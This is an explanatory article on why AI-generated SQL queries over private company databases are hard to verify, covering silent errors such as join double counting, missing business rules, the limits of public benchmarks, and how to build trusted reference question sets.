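# Checking AI-written SQL on private company databases

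## What a text-to-SQL system does and how its answers go wrong

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A sales manager types "What is the total value of the orders we have shipped?", a language model writes a query, and the database runs it and returns a number. Companies use these systems so that staff who cannot write SQL can get figures without waiting for an analyst. Most of these staff cannot read SQL either, so they have only the number to judge by. A wrong query often runs without an error message and returns a plausible number, and on a private database there is usually no trusted answer to compare it with.

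### Tables, joins and totals

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each table holds one kind of thing, each row describes one instance of it, and each column records one property. A small shop might have a table of orders:

| order_id | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |

and a table of shipments:

| shipment_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 |
| 13 | 2 |

Order 1 left the warehouse in two parcels and order 2 in one. The column `order_id` is the primary key of the orders table, so each value identifies exactly one row. The shipments table also has this column, as a foreign key that links each parcel to its order. The schema describes the tables, their columns and how they connect. It normally leaves out the data. For example, a schema shows that a customer table has a text column called `state`, but not whether California is stored as "California" or "CA".

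A query specifies what to return (`SELECT`), the table to take it from (`FROM`) and, where needed, a filter, which is a condition that rows must meet (`WHERE`). Aggregation turns many rows into one figure. `SUM` adds values, `COUNT` counts rows, `AVG` takes the mean, and `GROUP BY` does any of these separately for each month, region or product. A join combines two tables by pairing rows that match, usually on a key. It returns one row for every matching pair, so a row with two matches appears twice.

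### One question through a system

Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in a text-to-SQL system in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*. The system first cuts the schema down to the tables and columns that seem relevant. It puts these in the model's prompt, often with some stored values and a few example questions with their queries. The model then writes the query. Many systems add a last stage that looks for errors and tries to repair them.

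Real catalogues have many more than two tables, so the system must first find the ones a question needs. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built on 1,030 English-language tables from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. The better of its two search methods placed every table a question needed among the top five results for 65% of the English questions. When OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol was given those search results instead of the correct tables, its score for picking the expected columns and filter values fell from 0.87 to 0.62 out of 1. People also struggle to find the right tables. OpenAI's *Inside our in house data agent*, which describes a tool for the company's own staff, shows a query of more than 180 lines and says it is hard to tell whether the query joins the right tables. One employee quoted there spends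 "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ: "Some include logged-out users, some don't."

Back in the shop, the manager's question mentions shipped orders, so a model has good reason to bring in the shipments table. It might write this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS total_value
FROM orders AS o
JOIN shipments AS s ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

| total_value |
|---|
| 250 |

The right answer is 150. The join runs first and produces three rows, one per parcel, and each row carries the full amount of its order: 100, 100 and 50. `SUM` then adds up all three. A query that uses the shipments table only to decide which orders qualify leaves each order in place once:

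```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS total_value
FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM shipments);
```

| total_value |
|---|
| 150 |

The system now presents the result, perhaps as the sentence "The total value of shipped orders is 250." Nothing in the output shows the error, because both queries return one row and one column under the same heading, and neither produces a warning. Reading the wrong query piece by piece does not help much, since it uses the right tables, column and key. Changing the sum to `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` gives 150 here, but it will fail when two orders have the same amount. The size of the error depends on the data. The two queries return the same total as long as every order ships in a single parcel, so the wrong one could feed a monthly report for a year before the first split shipment makes its total wrong.

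Database practitioners know this problem well. *Symmetric Aggregates*, a community post about Google's reporting tool Looker, gives the rule that sums, averages and plain counts are safe only if they apply to the table the query starts from and no join can match one of its rows to several others. In the shop example, the joined query would also count 3 orders instead of 2 and give an average order of 83.33 instead of 75, but it would still correctly give the largest order as 100. Looker guards against the problem by writing SQL that counts each primary key once, as Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* explains. Snowflake, a database vendor, uses a graph of table relationships to prevent double counting in its text-to-SQL product.

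Even reference queries, which people wrote or approved as the right answers, can contain the mistake. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) documents a case in BIRD, a public reference set of questions paired with such queries. The question is what share of the playing cards without a power value have a French translation. The reference query joins the cards to a table with one row per card and language, then counts the joined rows, so a card with seven languages counts seven times in the denominator. The query returns 12.97%, while counting each card once gives 14,892 out of 31,053, or 47.96%.

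### Errors that stop a query and errors that do not

Some mistakes are easy to notice because the query fails to run. Shen and colleagues spent about 840 person-hours sorting 4,602 incorrect queries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, and found two groups of errors that normally cause this. Syntax errors break the grammar of the language or call a function the database lacks, such as `YEAR`, which works in the MySQL database system but not in SQLite. Schema errors refer to a table or column that does not exist where the query looks for it, and they caused 81% of the failures to run. A schema error can still go unnoticed, because if a query puts a non-existent column name in quotation marks, SQLite treats the name as text and runs the query anyway.

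All other errors are silent, meaning that the query runs and returns a plausible result but does not answer the question asked. Current models make far more silent errors than visible ones. In tests that Lageweg and colleagues published in November 2026, the models were given the correct tables. Of GPT 6 Sol's English queries, 1.0% failed to run, while 17.7% lacked a filter value that the reference query used. For Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, the figures were 2.6% and 19.0%. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) had GPT Sol propose up to four queries for each of 155 deliberately ambiguous questions. Six of its queries failed to run, and 177 ran but matched no reference answer. Of those 177, 15 returned the right data with the columns in a different order, which would not mislead anyone.

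Silent errors can be grouped by the part of the query they affect. A system can pick the wrong table when two look alike. In the Dutch statistics, "green energy" can include biomass in one table and exclude it in another, and either total looks reasonable. A system can also pick the wrong column. Shen and colleagues show a query that linked cards to card sets through two columns named `id`, although one identifies cards and the other identifies sets. Joins can lose rows as well as multiply them. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model's query counted friends for all 16 students in a database, while the reference queries used a join that dropped the two students without a friendship record.

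A query that filters for "California" in a column of two-letter codes finds no rows, and the empty result can make a user suspicious. A missing filter condition is harder to notice because the query returns too much rather than nothing. Aggregation errors include using the wrong denominator in a percentage, or taking the maximum of numbers stored as text, where 91.610 ranks above 257.320 because 9 comes after 2.

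Date rules are even harder, because a question's wording often leaves them unclear. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a request for the product categories with the highest share of California orders "shipped late in 2023". The system looks up how the database writes states and dates, drafts a query, detects that the year is missing and adds it. The repaired query selects orders *placed* in 2023, so it leaves out an order placed in December 2022 that shipped late in January 2023. The question could well be read to include that order, but the query still passes the system's own checklist.

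### How common each kind is

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) gives the most useful published breakdown of text-to-SQL errors on company data. It uses real questions from business users in areas such as finance, treasury and human resources, with the data anonymised. The breakdown covers 982 failed queries by Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, each with one main label.

| Main error | Share of failures |
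|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 54.6% |
| Wrong scope, such as reporting period, organisational unit or level of detail | 14.4% |
| Wrong aggregation | 10.0% |
| Other, including joins, calculations and syntax | 21.1% |

Missing, unnecessary or wrong conditions are probably the most common silent errors, though double counting through a join is the easiest to show on a page. *UniQL* (2026) tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on several database systems and found a similar pattern. Wrong values and filters were the largest class of failure in seven of them, including MySQL and SQLite.

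The ranking depends on the questions. When Liang and colleagues had an AI tool label 50 of GPT Sol's mismatched queries, 29 had the wrong output columns and only 8 had a wrong condition. Their questions came from a collection built around column names with near-synonyms, so column errors were to be expected. A company whose tables have many near-duplicate columns may see errors closer to this pattern than to the one in the table above.

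Failures can also be sorted by cause. Tian and Zhang took the questions from BIRD that six models got wrong. The largest models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and the rest were small open models, so the group is well behind the current state of the art. They attributed 41.3% of failures to misreading the database, such as wrongly assuming how a value is written in it, and 24.8% to misreading the question. In the remaining 33.9%, the model had apparently understood both but still wrote the wrong SQL. This group includes syntax errors. GPT-4o sorted the failures and was right in 88 of the 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand. It saw the question, the schema and the two queries, but not the reasoning of the model that wrote the SQL, so it had to infer what that model had understood from what it wrote.

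Tian and Zhang then let the model run small exploratory queries on the data before answering, and checked its SQL against simple rules drawn from the question. Misreadings of the database fell by 42% and faulty SQL by 19%, but misreadings of the question fell by only 6%. This difference gives some support to the split. A system can look up stored values to learn that California appears as "CA", but not to learn which orders the manager had in mind.

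### The checking problem

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on such a system therefore faces a narrower task than writing SQL: given a question, a query and a schema, decide whether the query answers the question. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, a study from Google, write it as a function,

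$$V(q, s, d) \mapsto v$$

where $q$ is the question, $s$ the SQL query and $d$ the schema. The output $v$ is either a plain accept or reject, or a score from 1 to 5 that becomes one once somebody sets a threshold. A procedure that does this without seeing a reference query is a verifier.

Checking a query is much easier when there is a reference query to compare it with. If an analyst has already written the second shop query, anyone can run both, see that one returns 250 and the other 150, and know that something is wrong. Researchers score systems this way, most often by execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query on one given database. But the manager's question is new, so it has no reference query. If a trusted query already existed, there would be little reason to ask a model.

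A wrong query can return the right number by accident, so the query itself has to be judged. Liang and colleagues describe a shop with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30 and a pending order with no amount recorded. `SUM` skips missing values, so a query that totals all orders and a query that totals only completed orders both return $100. Once someone enters $50 for the pending order, the first query returns $150 and the second still returns $100. If the question was about completed orders, the first query was wrong even when it returned $100.

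A checker that has only the question, the query and the schema can catch only the errors that those three reveal. It can catch the double counting in the first shop, because the schema shows that `order_id` is unique in the orders table but only a foreign key in the shipments table, so one order can have several shipments. If the schema lists only tables and columns, someone has to look at the data to see how "California" is spelled. The database may not record anywhere whether "shipped late in 2023" refers to the order date or the shipping date.

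## Why answers from a private company database are hard to check

The double count in the shop was easy to find because there were only two tables, the columns had clear names and the schema declared the key that linked them. A data warehouse, the large database where a company gathers records from its internal systems for analysis, often has many tables, unclear column names and no declared keys. Its figures also depend on business rules that are not in the schema, and many of the people and programs that might check an answer do not have permission to see the data.

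### Too many tables, with names that explain little

OpenAI's internal data agent works across 70,000 datasets, according to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can read a catalogue of that size to check one answer, and Gwimm and Eisenach (2026) point out in *Beyond the Harness*, a study from Amazon, that no language model can take in a full company catalogue at once. A checker therefore works from a selection of tables. If a query uses the wrong one of two similar tables, and the selection leaves out the right one, the checker has no reason to suspect an error.

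Similar names make checking harder. In *BenchPress*, Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues (2025) studied query logs from several organisations and found it common for many tables to share a column name, such as `user_id`, that identifies different things in each table. A query that joins tables on these columns runs without an error but pairs unrelated rows. In the data warehouse of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), several quite different queries can also correctly answer one question, because the warehouse stores copies of some query results alongside the original tables. A checker therefore cannot conclude that either of two queries is wrong just because they use different tables.

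*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that draws on three private warehouses, gives an example of how little column names can help. One question is about the rooms in MIT's Stata building and the courses that meet there. The query has to link `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in one table to `MEET_PLACE` in another, but the schema declares no foreign key between these columns, and their names have no word in common. The query must also filter on `FCLT_BUILDING_KEY = 32`, and only a third table, which the query does not use, shows that building 32 is the Stata building. With any other valid building number, the query would return a list of rooms that looks just as correct.

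The check that worked in the shop depended on knowing how the tables connect. In BEAVER, the average table can join with 9.8 others, compared with 1.6 in Spider and 2.5 in BIRD, the two older public benchmarks. ReFoRCE, the strongest text-to-SQL method Chen and colleagues tested, averaged 35.5 out of 100 for choosing the right joins. A model that cannot find the right join when writing a query may well miss a wrong one when checking it.

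*APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes company columns whose names reveal almost nothing and whose meaning is clear only from the stored values. Other columns stay unclear even after someone has looked at the values. A column of ones and zeros, for example, could hold counts or yes/no flags. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses the database of DevRev, a company whose software tracks support tickets and other work items. The database's schema includes a written description of each field, which records details such as whether a column of whole numbers holds counts or flags.

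### Rules that nobody wrote down

Most questions in EntSQL, the benchmark of real business questions from the previous section, depend on knowledge outside the database. Liao and colleagues found that 96.0% of the 1,066 questions need information that is in neither the question nor the schema, such as the company's definition of a metric, its fiscal year or how it groups products. They then had experts write queries for 212 of the questions, and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 212.

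| Information available | Experts | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Also a business document | 46.2% | 14.6% |
| Also short notes on the rules that apply, instead of the document | 84.0% | 20.3% |

Checking a query, like writing one, requires knowing the relevant business rule. Experts given only the question and schema matched the reference query a third of the time, so a reviewer with the same information has little basis for approving an answer. Written rules did not fully solve the problem. The documents averaged only about 3,600 to 5,300 tokens (word fragments), or a few pages, depending on the business area, yet the experts did far better when someone had picked out the relevant rule for them. Even with that help, 34 of their 212 queries did not match the reference.

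Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes an example from US health insurance. A user asked a data agent for the 30-day readmission rate of "MA members" with congestive heart failure, meaning the share who were back in hospital within 30 days. MA stands for Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare. A member enrols in one or the other, and different rules apply to each.

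The data came from a claims database, which used the label `MedicareAdvantage` with further subdivisions, and an enrolment system, which used `Advantage`. To reconcile them, the agent used the broader label that both systems shared and wrote the filter `plan_type = 'Medicare'`. The query was valid and returned a plausible rate, but the rate covered both groups of patients. A user reviewed it first and missed the error. A clinical reviewer caught it days later, and fixing it took weeks.

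Checks on grammar, data types and row counts could not detect the error here, because the query returned exactly the rows that its filter selected. Thoughtworks says the error arose before the SQL was written, when the agent matched the user's words to the two systems, and that most companies have no control at that step. This seems slightly too strong, because a reviewer who compared the question with the filter, and knew what MA meant, could have noticed that "Medicare" was too broad. But analysts kept the rule that the two groups must stay separate in their heads, so no program could use it. Thoughtworks is a consultancy that advises companies on such problems, and its account gives neither the client's name nor the size of the error. The account illustrates how such an error gets through, but not how often this happens.

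Large models make the same kind of mistake in tests. *Argo-Bench* (2026) uses a food delivery company simulated by a program, so its designers know the true state of the business. They describe the most instructive failures as "careful analyses of the wrong quantity". Careful work can make such an answer more convincing to a reviewer who does not know which quantity is correct.

### No trusted answers, and limited access to the data

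Most large companies keep logs of the queries their analysts have run, but these are hard to use as reference queries because they contain the SQL without the question it was written to answer. Wenz and colleagues note that working out the questions afterwards requires database administrators, whose time is expensive. Security rules can also limit access to the logs. Chen and colleagues could obtain only one month of logs and reports from their source organisations, and had 254 usable queries after manual review. New questions also arrive much faster than people can write trusted answers. Uber's text-to-SQL tool alone handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, according to Ma and colleagues.

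Company databases hold salaries, internal performance figures and other sensitive records, so companies rarely release them. A public model's training data cannot have included a company's internal codes and conventions, so the model has less information about a private database than about a public one. A company that wants an outside model to check answers must also decide whether to share its schema and sample values with the model's supplier. Withholding the values protects the data, but the model then cannot use them to check, for example, that 32 in a query refers to the right building.

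Gwimm and Eisenach collected 5,176 production queries from a large online retailer but could not re-run most of them, because their test system had no permission to read the tables or because the queries depended on intermediate data that nobody could reconstruct. They measured execution accuracy on only 102 queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's SQL returned the right result for 25.5% of these with ordinary table documentation, and for 33.3% with reference cards that a program had generated from past queries. With so few queries, the gain could be due to chance.

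For the rest, they mainly compared the structure of each generated query with that of the original, which is a weak substitute for comparing results. A query for Medicare Advantage patients and one for all Medicare patients can differ by a single filter value and so score as nearly identical. A correct query can also score poorly because it uses different tables from the original. In the retailer's data, the Claude setup with the highest structural similarity did not have the highest execution accuracy, though the two best setups differed by only three correct answers out of 102.

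Even for a checker with permission, queries may be slow or expensive to run. The Argo-Bench warehouse has 235 tables and 7.49 billion rows. Varadharajan and colleagues explain that company queries tend to be longer, run more slowly on nested data and fail in more ways, and that each failure can trigger another attempt. Checks that generate several queries for one question and compare their results are affected most, because each extra query adds time and expense.

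### Benchmarks that resemble company databases

Researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how well systems perform under these conditions. The table compares four of them with Spider and BIRD. Sizes are averages per database unless otherwise noted, and query lengths are in tokens.

| Benchmark | Source of the data | Schema size | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Public databases | 5 tables, 26 columns | Short queries, average length 22 | 91.2% |
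| BIRD | Larger public databases | 7 tables, 73 columns | Short queries, average length 37 | About 82% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Real data applications | 53 tables, 804 columns | Long analytical queries, average length 145 | 96.7% (May 2026) |
| BEAVER | Three private warehouses | 102 tables, 869 columns | Long analytical queries, average length 317 | 11.4% (by May 2026) |
| EntSQL | Company records and question logs | 35 tables and 1,489 columns in all | Business questions that need internal rules, average length 389 | 15.9% with business documents (June 2026) |
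| Data Agent Benchmark | Open data, altered to resemble company data | 2 to 2,754 tables per dataset | Questions that span several database systems | 57% (by October 2026) |

Ma and colleagues report the figure for Spider, and Chen and colleagues report the one for BIRD, which comes from a GPT-4o system. The scores for BEAVER, EntSQL and the Data Agent Benchmark come from models older than GPT 6 Sol and Claude 5 Sonnet, so the newest models would probably do better. But scores range from 11.4% to 96.7% among benchmarks that all aim to represent company work, and model progress alone can't explain such a wide range.

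The top score on Spider 2.0-Snow has risen fast. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model in late 2024, scores 23.58% with the basic agent that the benchmark's makers supply. In May 2026 the leading system scored 96.70%, according to a leaderboard snapshot in Varadharajan and colleagues' paper. Much of the rise comes from software that developers built around the models. Three systems on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* use the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, but score 25.78%, 38.39% and 61.43%. It is also easy to tune a system to this set of questions, because XLANG Lab released all the expected answers in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems. An audit that Ma and colleagues cite found annotation errors in 62.8% of the examples. If that figure is right and nobody has since repaired the examples, a score of 96.70% cannot mean that nearly all the answers were right.

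BEAVER is much closer to a private warehouse, but only 254 of its 9,128 questions come from real logs and reports. For the others, GPT-5.2 combined query patterns from those logs with randomly chosen tables and columns, and experts verified the results. These synthetic queries do not appear to have made the benchmark artificially hard, since ReFoRCE averaged 9.5% on them and 8.2% on the real ones. BEAVER is easier than daily use in one respect, because its annotators had to write questions that stated every condition in the SQL, while a manager who asks about "shipped orders" leaves conditions out.

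Among BEAVER questions that needed local knowledge, ReFoRCE answered 32.0% correctly when the SQL was simple and 5.4% when it was complex, averaged over seven models. When Chen and colleagues supplied the right tables, joins, columns, local facts and a breakdown of each question into steps, GPT-5.2's score rose from 10.8% to 30.1%. Finding the right information is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but most queries were still wrong when the model had all of it. In a sample of 275 queries that were wrong despite such help, the most common error, found in 22.8% of them, was grouping or ordering the rows incorrectly.

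For the Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies in different industries that were building data agents, then recreated the problems these companies reported using open datasets. They split tables across different database systems, wrote the same identifier in different formats and put values inside free text. Agents could use Python as well as SQL. The best of three agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 57% of the 104 questions correctly on a single attempt.

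That figure is higher than the BEAVER and EntSQL scores partly because the automatic scoring accepts a response that contains the complete right answer even if it also contains wrong information. Ma and colleagues also left out open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?", which have no single correct answer. Agents rarely chose the wrong data, and 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code. But most of the datasets have six tables or fewer, so this result is weak evidence of how often an agent would pick the wrong table from thousands.

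On Argo-Bench, which appeared in October 2026, the best of 14 models solved 34.8% of the tasks, a score between these results. Some of the tasks require the agent to take an action as well as report a fact.

### What a public score tells a company

Varadharajan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that scores on public benchmarks do not carry over to private databases. They tested systems that score between 63% and 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow using 900 questions about DevRev's production schema, and the scores fell to between 27% and 37%. The two benchmarks are difficult in different ways. Spider 2.0-Snow has thousands of flat tables, while DevRev has far fewer tables but 2,036 columns that each hold a list of records. For example, a ticket's `links` column can hold links to several other items, each with its own type, and a query has to unpack the list and select the right type before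 it can join anything. Spider 2.0-Snow has no columns whose schema describes such a structure, so a system can do well there without handling one.

The same researchers' system reached 91.7% on the DevRev questions. Another team might not get the same result, because several of the researchers work at DevRev, and they designed the system for this kind of schema and wrote the test. The gap still shows how much a system can gain from adapting to one database.

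*Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience at Intel on a smaller scale, with 30 questions about data that Intel collects from its customers' devices. Given the correct tables but no other help, GPT-4.1 answered 13 questions correctly. Adding descriptions from Intel's data dictionary raised this to 17, adding example queries raised it to 25, and adding automatic checks on the form of the SQL raised it to 27 (90%). When the system had to find the tables itself, its best result was 22 (73.3%). The model was already old and the sample is small, but documentation and example queries together nearly doubled its accuracy. A system may therefore succeed at a company that can supply both despite a low score on BEAVER, or fail at one that cannot despite a high score on Spider 2.0-Snow.

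Ma and colleagues add that public test questions have appeared in models' training data. A model may partly remember an answer on Spider, but not one about a company's own tables. Newer benchmarks face the same risk once they are public. Chen and colleagues have released 7,978 of BEAVER's 9,128 questions and keep the rest as a private test set.

Even a perfectly fair public test would not give a company its own accuracy, because staff ask a different mix of questions. If a share $w_k$ of a company's questions is of type $k$, and the system answers a fraction $a_k$ of that type correctly, its overall accuracy is

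$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k.$$

In BEAVER, ReFoRCE averaged 32.0% on simple questions that need local knowledge and 5.4% on complex ones. At those rates, the same system on the same database would answer 26.7% of a company's questions correctly if four in five were simple, but 10.7% if four in five were complex. Accuracy can differ as much between departments within one company. With the short notes on business rules, the systems that Liao and colleagues tested averaged 30.4% on human resources questions and close to zero on finance questions.

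A score also applies only to the setup that was tested. *SynthCorp* (2026), which describes a platform for building such benchmarks, reports tests of three models with four ways of reaching the same company data. Accuracy depended on both the model and how it reached the data. A company that buys a model for its leaderboard score but connects it to its data in another way is using a setup that the leaderboard did not test.

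Public scores still have some use. Large differences between methods tend to persist across benchmarks. DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL, two older methods, are near the bottom of the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard and also came last on BEAVER, far behind ReFoRCE. A company can reasonably use such results to rule out weak systems. It can also look for a benchmark whose tables and questions resemble its own and learn which mistakes to expect. But it cannot use public scores to predict what share of its own answers will be wrong, or to choose between two systems a few points apart. Wenz and colleagues conclude that companies have to test any model on their own data, in a secure environment, before deploying it.

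## Building a set of questions with trusted answers

A company needs its own reference set of questions and queries to test a system on its data. Building one takes time from the analysts who know the data best, and it is easy to do badly. Most researchers who rechecked widely used public reference sets found faults in at least a quarter of the examples.

### From a logged question to a reference query

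The questions should come from real users. *QueryGPT* (Johnson, Busch and Khune, 2024) describes how Uber took questions from the logs of its text-to-SQL tool, QueryGPT. For each one, the team checked by hand which business area it belonged to, which tables it needed and what the right query was. Recording the tables helps developers locate a failure. For example, a question about cancelled trips in Los Angeles might need a table of trips and a table of cities. If the system picks the cities table and a table of food deliveries, it scores 0.5 for table choice, and the developers know that the error began before it wrote the SQL. Uber also runs each test twice, once with the question alone and once with the right business area and tables supplied.

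Logged questions keep the wording that people use. Some Uber users wrote detailed requests, while others typed five words with spelling mistakes. A company without such a log can ask its experts for questions instead. For *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics*, Chen, Bundele and colleagues (2025) collected 133 questions this way from specialists in 10 product areas at LinkedIn. Experts tend to write clearer questions than their colleagues, so a system may score better on the experts' questions than in daily use. A company that has a log should draw questions from it at random, because people who choose by hand tend to pick questions they know how to answer.

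The next step is to settle what each question means with the owner of the data, before anyone writes SQL. At LinkedIn, "click-through rate" means different things to employees who work on notifications and those who work on search. One question in BIRD asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, but doesn't specify which year's race or whether the answer should be a name or an ID number. The owner should also decide which columns the answer needs. *SQLoom* (2026) reports a manual review of suspicious examples in Spider, which found underspecified questions whose reference queries had extra columns in 71 cases and missing columns in 37.

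Clarifying a question makes it fairer to score but also easier than the questions staff will ask, so it helps to keep the original wording as well. BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question selection from BIRD, has two corrected versions that differ in this way. According to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), one corrects 26.5% of the reference queries, 17.7% of the questions and 19.4% of the accompanying background notes. The other corrects only the queries, 16.1% of them, and leaves the unclear questions unchanged.

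An analyst then writes the reference query. Its result should not change from week to week, or a correct system will appear to fail when new data arrives. Alsie L. (2024) explains in *How we evaluate LLMs for SQL generation* that Dune, a blockchain data company, solves this by putting a fixed date or block number in the question. For example, the total supply of a token at a given block never changes. A fixed date or block number does not work for questions about "the last hour", so Dune accepts answers to those if they are close enough to the reference. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* recommends testing on a saved, versioned copy of the data. This keeps the results of both kinds of question stable if the copy also fixes what counts as "now".

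A second person should check the query. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends that several annotators agree on each reference query and that a program look for inconsistencies. Agreement doesn't rule out errors, though. BIRD's annotators worked independently and an expert reviewed the results, but many errors remained, probably in part because everyone relied on the same documentation. BIRD's notes on a database of Californian schools call the column `rtype` "unuseful", but its values separate schools from school districts. At least five reference queries about schools leave out the filter `rtype = 'S'`, and a reviewer who trusted the notes would approve all of them. Listing the column's values would probably reveal the problem. The second person should therefore look at the data as well as the SQL, and ideally write their own query before seeing the first one.

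Many questions have more than one right answer. Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn found that 60% of their 133 questions did, often because two tables held equivalent data, so they stored several reference queries for those questions. In the review of Spider, the most common confirmed fault, with 163 cases, was that the comparison of results had marked a correct query wrong. The data's owner should approve each alternative answer, ideally before anyone scores a system. Otherwise a team under pressure to show progress can count a failure as a success by declaring the system's answer acceptable.

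Finally, the company should keep some of the questions away from the developers. Once developers have studied and fixed a failure, success on that question is weak evidence that the system will handle new ones. The system can also copy an answer if the reference query gets into the store of examples it searches. LinkedIn's tool searches example queries from code and internal wikis and puts the relevant ones in the model's prompt. In a test with GPT-4o, removing these examples cut the share of correct or nearly correct answers from 49% to 24%. Once the team has studied a question, it can move it to the development set and replace it with a fresh one from the logs, which also keeps the set up to date. Uber has hundreds of thousands of datasets, so Johnson and colleagues chose questions that represented how people were using the tool at the time, rather than trying to cover every dataset.

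### Starting from SQL or from templates

When a company's logs hold only SQL, Wenz and colleagues' tool BenchPress works backwards from a logged query to the question it answers. It first splits a nested query into simpler parts. Then it looks up the tables involved and similar queries that people have already described, and a language model drafts four descriptions of each part. The tool merges these into a description of the whole query, which a person ranks, edits or discards. The person can also add local knowledge for the model to use on later queries, such as the fact that "J-term" at MIT means a one-month term in January.

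Wenz and colleagues tested BenchPress with 18 people. They grouped the participants by SQL experience, then randomly assigned each person to use BenchPress, a general chatbot, or no AI. Everyone described the same 30 queries from BIRD and BEAVER, the benchmark built from private warehouses.

| | BenchPress | General chatbot | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for 30 queries | 28.1 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 183.9 minutes |
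| Accuracy on BEAVER queries | 86.1% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy on BIRD queries | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.0% | 83.1% | 73.9% |

BenchPress took 85% less time than working by hand, or about one minute per query instead of six. Most of this saving came from using any language model, since the chatbot group was only four minutes slower than the BenchPress group. The two groups took almost exactly the same time on the BEAVER queries. BenchPress was more accurate than the chatbot on those harder queries, but the size of that gain is uncertain because each group had so few people.

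Accuracy here means only that the description matches the SQL, including its columns, calculations and grouping. The SQL itself may be wrong. Suppose an analyst at the shop in the first section had once run the query that counts split shipments twice. A model might well describe it as "the total value of shipped orders", and the reference set would then contain 250 as the trusted answer. The data's owner and a second reviewer still need to check any pair produced this way. The questions also tend to state every condition, as BEAVER's do, unlike those of real users. Working backwards is therefore a good way to cover the tables and joins that analysts use, but a poor way to test how a system handles vague questions.

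Query templates are a third source. A template pairs a question such as "What was total [measure] in [region] last [period]?" with SQL that has the same blanks, and a program fills them in. BEAVER's synthetic questions come from a related method. Templates make it cheap to test every region or every fiscal quarter. But a mistake in the template appears in every question made from it, and the questions are so similar that a system tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. The standard formula for such clustered samples gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

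$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of questions, $m$ is the number from each template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on questions from the same template. If 10 templates produce 30 questions each and $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 questions give about as much information as 19 independent ones. A company can still use templates and logged SQL to check rare but important calculations, as long as it reports those results separately from accuracy on real questions.

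### How often reference queries are wrong

A reference set is only useful if its answers are right. Tengjun Jin and three colleagues at the University of Illinois audited two public sets in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (January 2026). First, they had SAR-Agent, an AI reviewer running on OpenAI's o3 model, examine each example. It wrote a small query to test one aspect of the reference query, ran it on the database, and used the result to decide what to test next. After at most 30 rounds, it produced a report. Next, two of the researchers independently judged every example that SAR-Agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they searched the same databases for repeats of the mistakes they had found. For BIRD, one of the two sets, they also included errors from an earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise.

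They found faults in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). An example could have more than one kind of fault.

| Fault | Share of faulty BIRD Mini-Dev examples | Share of faulty Spider 2.0-Snow examples |
|---|---|---|
| Query misreads the data or schema | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Query does not follow the question's logic | 29.3% | 48.7% |
| Ambiguous question or unclear output | 29.7% | 23.7% |
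| Wrong domain knowledge | 10.7% | 11.8% |

Some of these faults would be easy to miss in any company. Four Spider 2.0-Snow queries select a date range but stop at midnight at the start of the last day, so they leave out nearly all of that day's rows. Three BIRD queries count kindergarten pupils in "grades 1 through 12". Not every faulty example has a wrong query, because the count also includes ambiguous questions. The Spider 2.0-Snow figure covers only the 121 of 547 examples whose queries were public, and it describes the August 2025 version. The benchmark's makers updated their reference queries that October.

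Faulty references can change which system appears best. Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from BIRD's development set, the public part that researchers use for testing, and found that 48 needed correction. They changed 41 queries, 19 questions and 17 background notes. They also changed the data for six examples, because wrong queries had returned the right result by chance. Then they ran 16 publicly available systems on both the original and corrected examples.

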